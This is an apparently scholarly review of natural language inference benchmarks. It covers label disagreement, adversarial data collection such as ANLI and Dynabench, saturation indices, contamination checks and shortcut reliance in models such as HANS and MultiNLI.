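AFLite has no verification step. SNLI and MultiNLI already had five labels for each development pair, so Phang and colleagues used them to see what kind of pairs the filter kept. The table shows how often the annotators' labels matched the official label when the strongest adversary was used as the filter.

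| Pairs | MultiNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Full development set | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| Deleted in the first round of filtering | 90.6% | 89.6% |
| Left after filtering | 73.2% | 73.2% |

An official label needs three votes out of five, so the lowest possible figure is 60%. The filtered sets are much closer to that minimum than the full sets. Le Bras and colleagues report a similar fall in human accuracy on SNLI, from 88.1% to 77.8%, after filtering with RoBERTa.

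They present six of the surviving examples as slightly more challenging and nuanced than the deleted ones. At least two have debatable labels. The premise "An older gentleman speaking at a podium" is labelled neutral towards the hypothesis "A man giving a speech", though many people would infer the speech. A premise in which a child kicks a football towards the goal is labelled as contradicting a hypothesis in which a player passes the ball, though the kick could be a pass. Phang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the pairs that survive filtering are difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

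### When more labels settle a dispute

Collecting more labels helps with some disputes but not others. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl distinguish careless mistakes, unclear guidelines, and legitimate differences of interpretation. One example of a legitimate difference is whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would say no, but some pedants and regulators have said yes. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* divides disputes in a similar way and lists ten specific sources. One is a loose relation between words, as when annotators must decide whether technological advances imply advances in electronics.

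In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether such disagreements are just noise. They took 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI, and asked 50 people to rate each pair on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true. After they removed unreliable raters and unusable pairs, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

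If every pair had one true answer and raters only made random errors, each pair's ratings would form a single bell curve around that answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings for each pair, fitted both a single curve and a mixture of curves to the rest, and checked which better predicted the ratings they had set aside. Most pairs fitted a single curve, but in 20% of all pairs a second group of ratings had substantial weight, and the mixtures generally made better predictions. Raters disagreed, for example, over whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

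More context didn't resolve the disagreements. In a separate experiment, the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 when people compared single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 when the premise was a whole paragraph. Some of that rise could be noise, because longer texts demand more attention. But the measure of separate opinions was no lower for paragraphs than for sentences, so there is no sign that longer premises would have produced agreement.

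In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset that includes 1,514 SNLI and 1,599 MultiNLI development pairs whose official labels had received only three of the five original votes. They collected 100 new labels for each pair from workers who had passed a test and continued to receive hidden check questions. The majority label changed on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs, or about 4% and 5% of the full development sets.

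Two SNLI pairs show what extra labels can and can't do:

- A woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original vote was three to two for entailment. Of the 100 new labels, 93 were neutral.
- A person glides with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety with it. The original vote was again three to two for entailment, but the new labels split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral.

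The first official label was wrong, and more votes corrected it. Such mistakes are easy to make with five votes because one of them is the writer's own label. If the writer intended entailment, only two of the other four people had to agree for it to win. Even if just 7% of people would choose entailment, at least two of the four would do so about 2.7% of the time. For the parachute pair, no number of votes will produce a meaningful majority.

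Nie, Zhou and Bansal also grouped the pairs by the entropy of their labels, H = −Σ p log p, where *p* is the proportion of people who chose each label. Entropy is zero when everyone agrees and highest when the labels are evenly split. Models trained on SNLI and MultiNLI were about 90% accurate on the group with the most agreement and about 50% accurate on the group with the least. A test made of a model's errors will therefore tend to contain pairs that people disagree on.

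Models could learn something about the majority view on contested pairs, though probably not on the most evenly divided ones. "What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?" goes a little too far in concluding that a model can only guess the majority opinion when agreement is low. RoBERTa-large matched the majority on only 79% of all the relabelled SNLI pairs and 64% of the MultiNLI pairs. But when another 100 people labelled a sample of 200 pairs from each dataset, their majority matched the first group's on 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MultiNLI pairs.

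A test can also score how well a model represents the disagreement. Nie, Zhou and Bansal compare the proportions of people who chose each label, *p*, with the model's probabilities, *q*, using the Jensen–Shannon distance:

JSD = √[½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)], where m = (p + q)/2.

The distance is zero if the two match exactly. On the MultiNLI pairs, it was 0.07 between the two groups of people and at least 0.31 between people and each model. Giving all three labels equal probability scored 0.30, slightly better than any of the models. The models had trained on single labels, which don't show how people's answers are split.

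### How ANLI and WANLI settle disputes

ANLI uses majority votes, and Nie and colleagues discarded pairs on which the verifiers reached no agreement. This makes the labels more reliable but excludes some cases where people legitimately disagree.

When two reviewers disagree about a pair, WANLI keeps it and picks one of their labels at random. Given how common each label is, two reviewers would agree by chance on about 39% of pairs, so WANLI's kappa of 0.60 implies that they agreed on about 76%. Roughly a quarter of the labels would then have been picked at random. Some of these pairs may have two reasonable labels, but the test accepts only one.

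Extra labels are affordable for a test set, even if they would be too expensive for a large training set. Bowman and Dahl assume at least 45 seconds per label and pay of $15 an hour. At that rate, ten labels for each of 3,000 pairs would take 375 hours and cost about $5,600. ChaosNLI's workers took a median of 10 to 13 seconds per NLI label and earned about five cents for each. At that pay, the same 30,000 labels would cost about $1,500 before platform fees and quality checks. A builder can then discard the pairs on which annotators remain divided, accept more than one answer, or score models against the full distribution of labels.

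### Whether outside knowledge belongs in the test

Even a test with correct labels may measure something other than inference. Liu and colleagues raised this objection to ANLI because its examples often require outside facts. For instance, a pair may depend on knowing that Rwanda has no coast. If entailment concerns only what follows from the text, a model that gets such a pair wrong may lack that fact rather than the ability to draw inferences.

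This dispute is almost as old as the task. As Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recount, Zaenen and colleagues argued in 2005 that the PASCAL definition should limit the use of world knowledge and separate entailment from what a speaker merely suggests. Manning replied in 2006 that the task should be natural for untrained annotators and that programs should model the inferences people make, including those based on world knowledge or on what a speaker suggests. Later datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI, have mostly followed Manning.

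The usual figure for ANLI, 58%, also overstates how many examples need outside facts, because it covers every kind of reasoning beyond the text, including judgements about how plausible an event is. Williams and colleagues counted facts separately and found that about 19% of the examples in round 1 and about a quarter in rounds 2 and 3 required them. These counts are rough, since two linguists who tagged the same 200 examples agreed on such narrower types of reasoning only 75% of the time on average.

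Manning's reply is convincing about what NLI is. Inferring that a lamppost was stationary is an ordinary part of reading, and a test without such cases would leave out much of what people do with text. But the objection still matters for diagnosis, because a model can fail because it lacks a fact, or succeed without using the premise because it has already learned that the hypothesis is true. One way to check whether a missing fact caused a failure is to add the fact to the premise and run the model again. If the model now succeeds, it probably lacked the fact. If it still fails, missing knowledge is unlikely to be the only cause.

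### The case against adversarial tests

Bowman and Dahl set out four criteria for a sound benchmark:

1. **Validity.** Doing well on the test should mean doing well on the task, for the kind of text the test covers. The examples must therefore cover the full range of relevant language and skills, with too few artefacts for a model to get near human accuracy without those skills.
2. **Reliable labels.** Builders should remove wrong labels and deal properly with ambiguous examples.
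3. **Statistical power.** The test should be large and hard enough to detect any difference between models that matters.
4. **Social bias.** The test should reveal harmful biases, such as a tendency to associate jobs with one gender, and shouldn't reward models for having them.

They believed that no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four in 2021. They estimated that a few thousand test examples are enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 81%. A rise from 98% to 98.1% removes the same proportion of errors, but they said that detecting it takes about 100 times as many examples. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion suggests about 12 times as many. Each ANLI round has only 1,000 or 1,200 test examples, so small differences in accuracy within a single round mean little.

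Their case against adversarial collection rests mainly on validity, and it has four premises:

- **Failure isn't the goal.** Choosing examples that a model gets wrong guarantees a low score for that model. It doesn't guarantee that the examples represent the task.
- **Selection narrows coverage.** It can remove skills that the task requires but the adversary already has.
- **Selection rewards difference.** A new model can beat the adversary by making fewer mistakes or just by making different ones. A developer could even pretrain a model on different text so that its mistakes don't coincide with the adversary's.
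- **There is a better remedy.** Builders can deal with artefacts, bad labels and small test sets directly, while still using ordinary test sets.

Nie and colleagues anticipated some of this in the ANLI paper. They present ANLI as a test that researchers can keep updating by collecting another round of examples against a stronger model. They also point out that the method works with any adversary, so researchers could use a more diverse group of models. They add that writers have an incentive to be creative, and that verification, the main extra cost, would be a good idea for ordinary datasets too. Le Bras and colleagues defend filtering for a different reason. They argue that ordinary test sets make models look more capable than they are, because so many of the examples contain artefacts.

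These answers address some of the premises better than others. Most defenders would agree that the goal isn't to make models fail, and ANLI's verification and variety of inference types show that its builders wanted more than low scores. A diverse group of adversaries would reduce the advantage a model gets from being different from the adversary, but ANLI used only BERT and RoBERTa, and the results of Phang and colleagues show that the test does put the adversary at a disadvantage. New rounds do little to improve coverage, because selecting examples that a stronger adversary gets wrong removes tests of more skills. Keeping the earlier rounds in the test helps, but even round 1 leaves out whatever BERT could already do.

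The last premise is the least certain. Bowman and Dahl suggest having experts add examples to crowdsourced tests, or paying writers bonuses for avoiding overused words, but they admit it will be hard to show convincingly that such changes produce a valid test. Their argument is therefore strongest against ranking models by an adversarial test alone, and much weaker if an ordinary test is used alongside it to cover the skills that adversarial selection removes.

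Bowman and Dahl see a place for periodic adversarial competitions alongside ordinary tests. People would try to fool each of several models, and the organisers would compare how hard it was to find valid examples that did so. Because each model would face examples aimed at its own weaknesses, no single model would be put at a disadvantage. ANLI's verified error rates similarly measure how often people succeed in fooling a model with valid examples.

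## Deciding when a test set has saturated

Even a fair test with sound labels stops being useful for ranking models once the best ones all get nearly the same score. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a test saturated when the differences between the best models are too small to distinguish from chance and their scores are close to the highest the test allows.

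Akhtar and colleagues call a test stagnated if the best models score alike but well below that ceiling. A stagnated test can become useful again when a better kind of model arrives. For example, when Nie and colleagues released ANLI, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet models trained on all the available data scored between 43.5% and 48.3% on the third round. The round barely separated them because all three did badly, but ANLI has separated later models well.

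A test can also remain unsaturated after models reach human accuracy. On a sample of HANS, crowdworkers scored 76% and three linguists scored 97%. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports 82% for GPT-4o, which is higher than the crowdworkers' score but 15 points below the linguists'.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues also define an index that runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the top scores get closer together. It compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, on a test of *n* items:

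SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)

SE estimates how much the gap between the two models would vary by chance. The usual formula divides by *n*, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n by default. Their tests range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and if they divided by *n*, the largest tests would hardly ever count as saturated. They call an index high at 0.7 or more, very high at 0.9 or more, and very low below 0.01.

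Suppose that the best model scores 80% and the fifth best scores 76% on 1,200 items, the size of ANLI's third round.

| | Default adjustment (√n) | Plain sample size (n) |
|---|---|---|
| Number the formula divides by | 34.6 | 1,200 |
| Standard error of the gap | 9.9 points | 1.7 points |
| Gap divided by standard error | 0.40 | 2.37 |
| Index | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Category | High | Very low |

The same scores can therefore suggest that a test is highly saturated or that it works well, depending on which sample size the calculation uses. By default, a 1,200-item test with a best score of 80% counts as highly saturated if the fifth-ranked model scores within about 6 points of the best. With the plain sample size, that gap must be about 1 point or less.

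The index also depends on how many models are compared. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, the five best scores on MultiNLI are 89.3%, 88.9%, 88.8%, 87.8% and 81.5%. Comparing the first with the fifth gives an index of about 0.09, which is low, while comparing the first with the third gives 0.99.

Akhtar and colleagues tested both choices on their own data. The order of the tests hardly changed, with rank correlations of about 0.9. But using the third-best model instead of the fifth left only 48% of the tests in the same category, and using the plain sample size left only 18%. The index is therefore better for comparing many tests than for deciding whether to retire one.

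The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it takes the best score so far as the ceiling. ANLI's third round gets an index of 0.85 in the year of its release if we compare the best and third best of the three models that Nie and colleagues trained on all their data. Anyone who uses the index should also look at how high the scores are.

For a single test, comparing two models item by item is more informative. In the invented case, the better model gets 48 more items right. Suppose that only the better model is right on 84 items, and only the other model is right on 36. If the models were equally good, the difference over these 120 items would have a standard deviation of about 11 items (√120), so a lead of 48 is very unlikely to be chance. The index does not detect this because it treats the two scores as independent, although both models answered the same questions.

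None of these calculations accounts for differences in how researchers run a test. Min and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 91% on MultiNLI's matched development set without solved examples in the prompt. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* reports that the same model scored 81.5% on 2,000 pairs from that set, also without examples. Sampling error on 2,000 pairs is less than one point, so most of the gap must come from the prompt, the scoring or the version of the model. Scores from different studies can't show that a test has saturated unless the set-ups match.

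### Scores on the three tests since their release

Developers of large language models rarely report NLI scores. According to Madaan and colleagues, the only major release paper to include one by 2024 was GPT-3's, and that score covered only part of ANLI. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) also report finding few scores for current models and say that attention has moved to broader tests of knowledge and reasoning. Most later scores come from academic studies.

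Three studies from 2026 include results on ANLI. Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, fine-tuned a small language model on NLI data that included ANLI's training set. Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, varied the length and number of solved examples they gave to six open models. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* tested eight large language models with an instruction to answer in one word and no solved examples. The table shows the best or most relevant result from each study and two earlier results.

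| Study | Model | Method | ANLI items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues, 2024 | Best of six Llama 3.1 and Mistral models | Solved examples in the prompt, lettered options | Round 3 development set, 1,200 | Under 70% |
| Stacey and colleagues, 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Fine-tuning on SNLI | Round 3 | 61.5% |
| Boufouss and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Fine-tuning on NLI data including ANLI | Round 3 test set, 1,200 | 55.3% |
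| Perez and colleagues, 2026 | Gemma 3 27B | 24 solved examples in the prompt | Round 3, number not stated | 66.84 (macro-F1) |
| *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, 2026 | GPT-4o | No solved examples | All three test sets, 3,200 | 71.4% |
| *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | No solved examples | All three test sets, 3,200 | 75.2% |
| *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, 2026 | Grok 4.7 | No solved examples, reasons before answering | First 400 items per task | 77.9% |

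(Macro-F1 is not accuracy. It combines, for each label, how often the model is right when it uses the label and how many of that label's pairs it finds, then averages the three results. The 66.84 is also the best of many combinations of examples, so it probably flatters the model slightly. Without examples, Gemma scored 60.0.)

The last three scores are averages over the three rounds, so they can't be compared with scores on round 3 alone, which is harder. On the same average, the RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues trained on all the training data scored 55.7% in 2019, and GPT-3 scored 37.0% on their leaderboard. Large language models have gone from barely above chance to more than 75% in about six years.

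ANLI still separates the models tested in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*. Excluding Grok, which answered fewer items, the five best models score between 57.7% and 75.2%. Their saturation index is about 0.02 even with the default adjustment. But the study didn't test Claude, Gemini or any GPT model newer than GPT-4o. ANLI scores for the strongest models of late 2026 are hard to find, and we can't estimate them from the scores of these weaker models.

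On HANS, the BERT model that McCoy and colleagues tested in 2019 averaged 55%. Min and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-3.5 scored 75%. In their own test on all 30,000 pairs, GPT-4o scored 82% with no solved examples in the prompt and with neutral and contradiction merged into one label. RoBERTa-large had already scored higher than both in 2022, reaching 89.28% after training on WANLI.

HANS has not become easier. Min and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI ten times and averaged 52% on HANS, and Ravuru and Srivastava got 52.4% from the same kind of model a year later. Repeating an old baseline like this is an easy way to check that a rise in scores comes from the models and not from a change in how researchers run the test.

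WANLI has the fewest reported scores. In 2022, RoBERTa-large scored 64.62% after training on MultiNLI and 75.40% after training on WANLI. In 2025, Stacey and colleagues got 62.6% with Gemini 2.0 Flash fine-tuned on SNLI. These results don't suggest that WANLI has saturated, but they are too few and too different in set-up to settle the question. Newer scores on WANLI are hard to find, as are scores for the strongest models on HANS.

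### Similar training data and old adversaries

A model can improve on a test by training on examples like those in it. The small Qwen model that Boufouss and colleagues used scored at chance on all three ANLI rounds before fine-tuning. Afterwards, it scored 70.4%, 57.2% and 55.3%.

They also trained a version whose only input was simple facts extracted from the sentences, such as "girl CapableOf play", and related facts from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge. After training on SNLI alone, this version scored between 28.5% and 33.0% on the three rounds, no better than guessing. After further training on ANLI, it scored 57.6%, 48.0% and 44.9%. Adding about 600,000 pairs from MultiNLI and FEVER raised its average by only 0.6 points, so for this model the kind of training data mattered far more than the amount.

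ANLI's training set is public, so a developer could include it when fine-tuning a general-purpose model. A model that scores high without solved examples in its prompt may therefore still have trained on ANLI.

Another part of the rise comes from comparing new models with RoBERTa, the adversary that writers had to fool in rounds 2 and 3. This lowers RoBERTa's scores on those rounds. The fine-tuned Qwen model is 3.4 points behind RoBERTa on round 1 but 10.9 points ahead on round 3. XLNet is a better baseline because it was never an adversary.

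| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 70.4% | 57.2% | 55.3% |
| Lead over RoBERTa | −3.4 | 8.3 | 10.9 |
| Lead over XLNet | 2.8 | 6.5 | 7.0 |

Boufouss and colleagues overlook this handicap when they describe the version that saw only facts as competitive with strong text models on the two hardest rounds. That version matches RoBERTa's published scores on rounds 2 and 3, but trails them by 16 points on round 1, which targeted BERT.

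However, ANLI's use of older models as adversaries can't explain why later language models do so much better than GPT-3. Nie and colleagues didn't use GPT-3 as an adversary either, so they didn't select examples for fooling it.

### General gains in ability

Better general language ability is the natural explanation for the rest of the rise, and Madaan and colleagues provide some evidence for it. They trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters from scratch on the same mixture of text, without fine-tuning either on NLI, and tested both during training with four solved examples in the prompt. The larger model began to improve on ANLI after about 250 billion tokens and passed a fine-tuned BERT after about 500 billion. The smaller one improved much more slowly. After 2 trillion tokens, it was still no better than chance on HANS, SNLI and MultiNLI.

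*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* similarly compares the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3, which were trained on the same data. The larger one scored 61.6% on ANLI and the smaller one 51.4%.

In both comparisons, the test items were equally likely to appear in the two models' pretraining data, so exposure alone can't explain the gap. Memorisation could still explain part of it, because larger models tend to memorise more of their training data. But larger models improve even without any NLI training, which suggests that much of the improvement on ANLI is real.

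### Contamination

A test is contaminated for a model if its items were in the model's training data. To measure the effect, Madaan and colleagues calculated what percentage of each item's tokens belonged to a run of eight tokens that also occurs in the pretraining data. They then removed the items above some threshold and compared the scores:

estimated gain = accuracy on all items − accuracy on the items left.

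If a model had memorised answers, it would do worse on the items left after the flagged ones were removed, and the estimated gain would be positive. On SNLI and MultiNLI, a low threshold flagged a large part of the data, but the gain stayed close to zero. On HANS, there was almost nothing to remove. Madaan and colleagues conclude that contamination plays no part in the high scores on NLI tests.

The conclusion is less secure for ANLI. Nearly every ANLI item contained at least one matching run, so the strictest threshold left very few items for comparison. The estimated gain then rose sharply and changed erratically as Madaan and colleagues added items back. They plausibly attribute this to the small number of clean items, but that means we can learn little about ANLI from the strictest version of the check. They also checked only the two models they had trained, not the released Llama and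 Mistral models whose scores they report.

A match in the pretraining data doesn't always mean that a model has seen the test item. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* searched OLMo's public pretraining data for runs of 13 tokens and found the premises of 72% of the items in ANLI's first round and 71% in its second, compared with 21% for MultiNLI. Longer hypotheses matched only 1–4% of the time in both datasets. Most ANLI premises come from Wikipedia, which is in almost every pretraining corpus. Training on a Wikipedia passage may help a model interpret it, but the passage doesn't contain the test item's label.

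The same study hid a word in each test item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to restore it. When the word occurred nowhere else in the item, the model succeeded about as often on ANLI as on MultiNLI. This gives no sign that the model had memorised ANLI in particular, although it could have seen both datasets.

These checks make wholesale memorisation unlikely for the models they cover. They can't clear GPT-4o or Grok, whose training data is not public.

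### Disputed labels

If some labels are wrong or arbitrary, scores can level off below 100% even though the models are still improving. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MultiNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B, their largest model, got wrong, and found room for interpretation in every one.

In one pair, the premise is that you could annex Cuba "but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is "Annexing Cuba is a great idea." The official label is contradiction, but the model answered neutral, as did 31 of the 100 people who labelled the pair for ChaosNLI. In another pair, the premise is that somebody thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's, and the hypothesis is that they thought they would like working on Liddy's campaign the best. The official label is neutral, but the model and 66 people chose entailment.

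Forty errors are a small sample. Even if 7% of the model's mistakes were clear-cut, a sample of 40 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. The published examples come from ChaosNLI, which includes only pairs on which the original annotators had split, so these examples may be more debatable than the model's errors in general. Disputed labels can also raise a model's score. For the premise "Sorry but that's how it is" and the hypothesis that there are no apologies about it, the model got credit for answering contradiction, though more people chose entailment.

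Madaan and colleagues then rescored six models on all the MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI, using the majority label from the 100 people. Llama 3.1 405B's score rose from 64.04% to 69.67% and the 70B version's rose from 57.66% to 67.54%, but one Mistral model's fell by 2.5 points. The six models' scores give an average gain of about four points, although the paper reports a little over five. Better labels would raise the top scores, but even the best model disagreed with the majority on almost a third of these pairs.

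These disputes limit how high a model can score. The new majority labels differ from the official ones on about 5% of MultiNLI's development set, so a model that always gave the majority's answer would score about 95%.

For WANLI, the limit is probably lower. If its two reviewers disagreed on about 24% of pairs and the published label is a random choice between their answers, even an ideal model would match the label on only about half of those pairs, for an expected score of about 88%. Models that all scored 87% could therefore have saturated the test set, even though they would seem to have 13 points left to gain.

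ANLI's limit is higher. The linguist who reviewed its development sets disagreed with only 2% to 3% of the labels and found about another 3% ambiguous, so disputed labels are unlikely to be the main reason the scores in the table stay below 78%.

### What predicts saturation across 60 tests

To see which kinds of test saturate, Akhtar and colleagues calculated their index for 60 text-based tests of language models. They took most of these from developers' reports and widely cited papers, and 23 researchers recorded properties such as age, size and whether the test items were public. Twenty-nine tests had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above. The default adjustment always raises the index, so fewer tests would count as highly saturated if the index used the plain sample size.

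When Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together, age and the number of test items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older tests were more saturated, but the trend was modest when age was considered alone. Among tests less than two years old, 42.9% had a high saturation index, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. The number of citations no longer predicted saturation once they accounted for age.

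Part of the effect of size comes from how the index is calculated. If the best score is 80% and the fifth best is 76%, the index is 0.95 for a test with 100 items but 0.63 for one with 10,000. Larger tests detect smaller differences, but the effect of size doesn't show that enlarging a test keeps models from reaching its ceiling.

Akhtar and colleagues found no clear benefit from keeping test items private, and they reject the hypothesis that public tests saturate faster. But only four of the 60 tests were private. If privacy halved the chance of saturation from 50% to 25%, two or more of the four private tests would still be saturated about 26% of the time, so a comparison this small could easily miss a large effect. The advice not to rely on privacy alone is sensible, but the evidence doesn't show that privacy doesn't help.

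The 14 tests built from templates, as HANS is, were not significantly more saturated than the other 46. Tests assembled by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced tests of a similar age.

These results are correlations. Older tests may be more saturated because developers have spent years optimising for them, or because they were built for weaker models. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify the cause from their data. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to follow similar tests over time, with some public and some private from the start.

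### Mastering a test and mastering the task

When the top models all score near the ceiling of a valid test, they may have mastered the task. But they may also have used shortcuts, or differ in ways the test doesn't cover. Scores on that test alone can't show which is true.

The two OLMo models that differ by 10.2 points on ANLI score 88.8% and 89.3% on MultiNLI, a difference of only 0.5 points. So the larger model is better at some kinds of inference, but MultiNLI no longer shows it.

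Nor does 89% on MultiNLI mean that a model has mastered inference. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* removed all the nouns from the test pairs and calculated how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance).

When nouns were removed from the sentences, the larger OLMo model kept 70% of its advantage on MultiNLI but only 19% on ANLI. People find many sentences without nouns hard or impossible to label, so a model that still does well on them must be using cues that people don't need.

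Grok 4.7 was the exception, scoring higher on ANLI (77.9%) than on MultiNLI (71.8%) and keeping similar shares of its advantage on both, 38% and 43%. Reasoning before answering may make a model rely less on MultiNLI's cues, and perhaps make it less likely to guess the dataset's more debatable labels. But this result comes from one model and a small number of items.

Even a perfect HANS score shows only that a model doesn't use the three heuristics on HANS's 30 kinds of sentence. The model could still treat negation as a sign of contradiction, for example, because HANS doesn't test for that.

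A model's HANS score can rise because of a new bias. Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o a formal graph of each sentence's meaning in its prompt, showing who did what to whom. Accuracy rose from 82% to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MultiNLI. They found that the graphs exaggerated small differences between sentences and made the model reject more hypotheses. This helps on HANS, where sentences that look almost the same often differ in meaning, but hurts on pairs that express the same meaning in different words.

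Some saturated tests can still be informative if researchers score them differently. Madaan and colleagues compared the probability a model gave each label with the proportion of people who chose it. Larger models came closer to the human proportions, but even the best were much further from them than two groups of people were from each other. This measure can distinguish models with similar accuracy, at least on items with many human labels.

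Whether a test has saturated also depends on which models are being compared. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), which presents a reasoning test that is close to saturation, points out that such a test can remain useful for small models designed to run cheaply. Someone choosing between models with a few billion parameters may still learn a good deal from MultiNLI or HANS, even if the largest models all score the same.

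## Replacing a saturated test set

When a test has saturated, its builders can collect another round of examples from people, have language models write the examples, edit the existing items, or switch from NLI to another task.

### Dynabench and a fourth round of ANLI

Nie and colleagues intended ANLI to continue as long as people could fool the latest models. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned ANLI's procedure into a permanent website where anyone could try to fool a live model. They could also check which words influenced the model's prediction. The site opened with four tasks: NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection.

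The NLI task started from ANLI's three rounds, and collection of a fourth had begun by 2021. The new round used two adversary models with different architectures, which should spread across both the disadvantage that only RoBERTa had in rounds 2 and 3.

Kiela and colleagues list 170,294 NLI examples, with a verified error rate of 33.24%. ANLI's three rounds account for 169,265 of these, so the fourth round had produced only about 1,000. The error rate must also come mainly from the fourth round, because the rates in ANLI's rounds were between 8% and 18%.

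The fourth round has not replaced ANLI. Between 2024 and 2026, Madaan, Stacey, Boufouss, Perez and their colleagues all tested models on the original rounds, as did *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*. Other work improved the platform. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) had developers upload their models for testing instead of reporting their own scores, and *Dynatask* (2022) let other researchers set up tasks.

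According to Kiela and colleagues, writing and checking an example cost about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MultiNLI and $1.00 for ANLI. A further round would cost more if the models were harder to fool, because writers must submit about 1/*f* hypotheses for each one that can enter the test set, where *f* is the verified error rate. This number was between five and six in ANLI's first round and about 12 in its second, and it would be 100 for a model that people could fool 1% of the time. Kiela and colleagues bet that adversarial tests would last long enough to justify the expense. This has held for ANLI so far, since in 2026 it still distinguished between models that MultiNLI could not.

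### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds of NLI collection, on a scale small enough to finish each round in about a day. They used ten passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and two labels, entailed and not entailed. Three separate groups of crowdworkers each wrote 550 hypotheses per round:

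- The first group worked without a model.
- The second tried to fool a RoBERTa model that stayed the same throughout.
- The third tried to fool a model that started out identical but was retrained after every round on everything the group had written.

Other workers checked all the hypotheses, whether or not they had fooled a model. Wallace and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on each group's data and tested it on 979 pairs that NLI researchers had written about the same passages without a model in the loop.

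After four rounds, the first group's data, written without a model, was still ahead. After 20 rounds, a model trained on the third group's data was 84.4% accurate and made 26% fewer errors than one trained on the first group's data, which implies about 79% accuracy for the first group. People scored 93.2%.

Examples from the third group cost about twice as much as ordinary ones. Wallace and colleagues argue that they were still better value, but this can only be true when collection runs for many rounds, because after four rounds the ordinary examples were both cheaper and more useful.

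The next table compares the three sets of data. ALBERT is a model that nobody had tried to fool.

| | No model | Fixed model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses kept after checking | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| ALBERT's accuracy on the researchers' test | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |
| Hypothesis-only accuracy | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Always answering "not entailed" | 58.5% | 56.3% | 54.6% |
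| Entailed share of pairs with over 90% word overlap | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |
| Entailed share of all pairs | 41.5% | 43.7% | 45.4% |

For ALBERT, the third group's data reduced errors by only 16% compared with the first group's, so some of the benefit was probably specific to RoBERTa. A model that saw only the hypotheses still beat the majority baseline by 15 points on the third group's data, not much less than the 17 points on the first group's. But word overlap had almost stopped predicting entailment.

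None of this carried over to other tests. On HANS and MultiNLI's mismatched half, the models trained on each group's data did about as well as the model they all started from. That model had already trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER, and 7,000 new examples may be too few to undo what it had learned.

The study was about training data, but it also shows test builders that a low fooling rate doesn't show that a model has reached human accuracy. The retrained model became harder to fool over the 20 rounds but ended up nine points below people on the independent test.

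### When more rounds stop helping

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, studied mathematically whether models must keep improving as the rounds continue. In the basic version of their theory, each round has three steps:

1. Developers train a model that gets at most a fraction ε of the current data wrong.
2. Annotators find all the examples in the whole task that this model gets wrong.
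3. The next round's data is an even mixture of the starting data and every set of errors found so far.

At the end, the models vote on each example. If training were perfect (ε = 0), no model would repeat an earlier model's mistake. With three models, at most one could then be wrong about any example, so the majority would always be right.

Now suppose training is imperfect but the starting data represents the whole task. The first model is wrong on at most ε of the task. Its errors make up half of the second model's data, and the second model gets at most ε of that data wrong, so it repeats at most a fraction 2ε of the first model's errors. The two models are therefore both wrong on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of the task. By the same reasoning, the first and third models are both wrong on at most 3ε², and the second and third on at most 6ε². The vote is wrong only where at least two models are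 wrong, so its error is at most 11ε², or 2.75% if ε is 5%.

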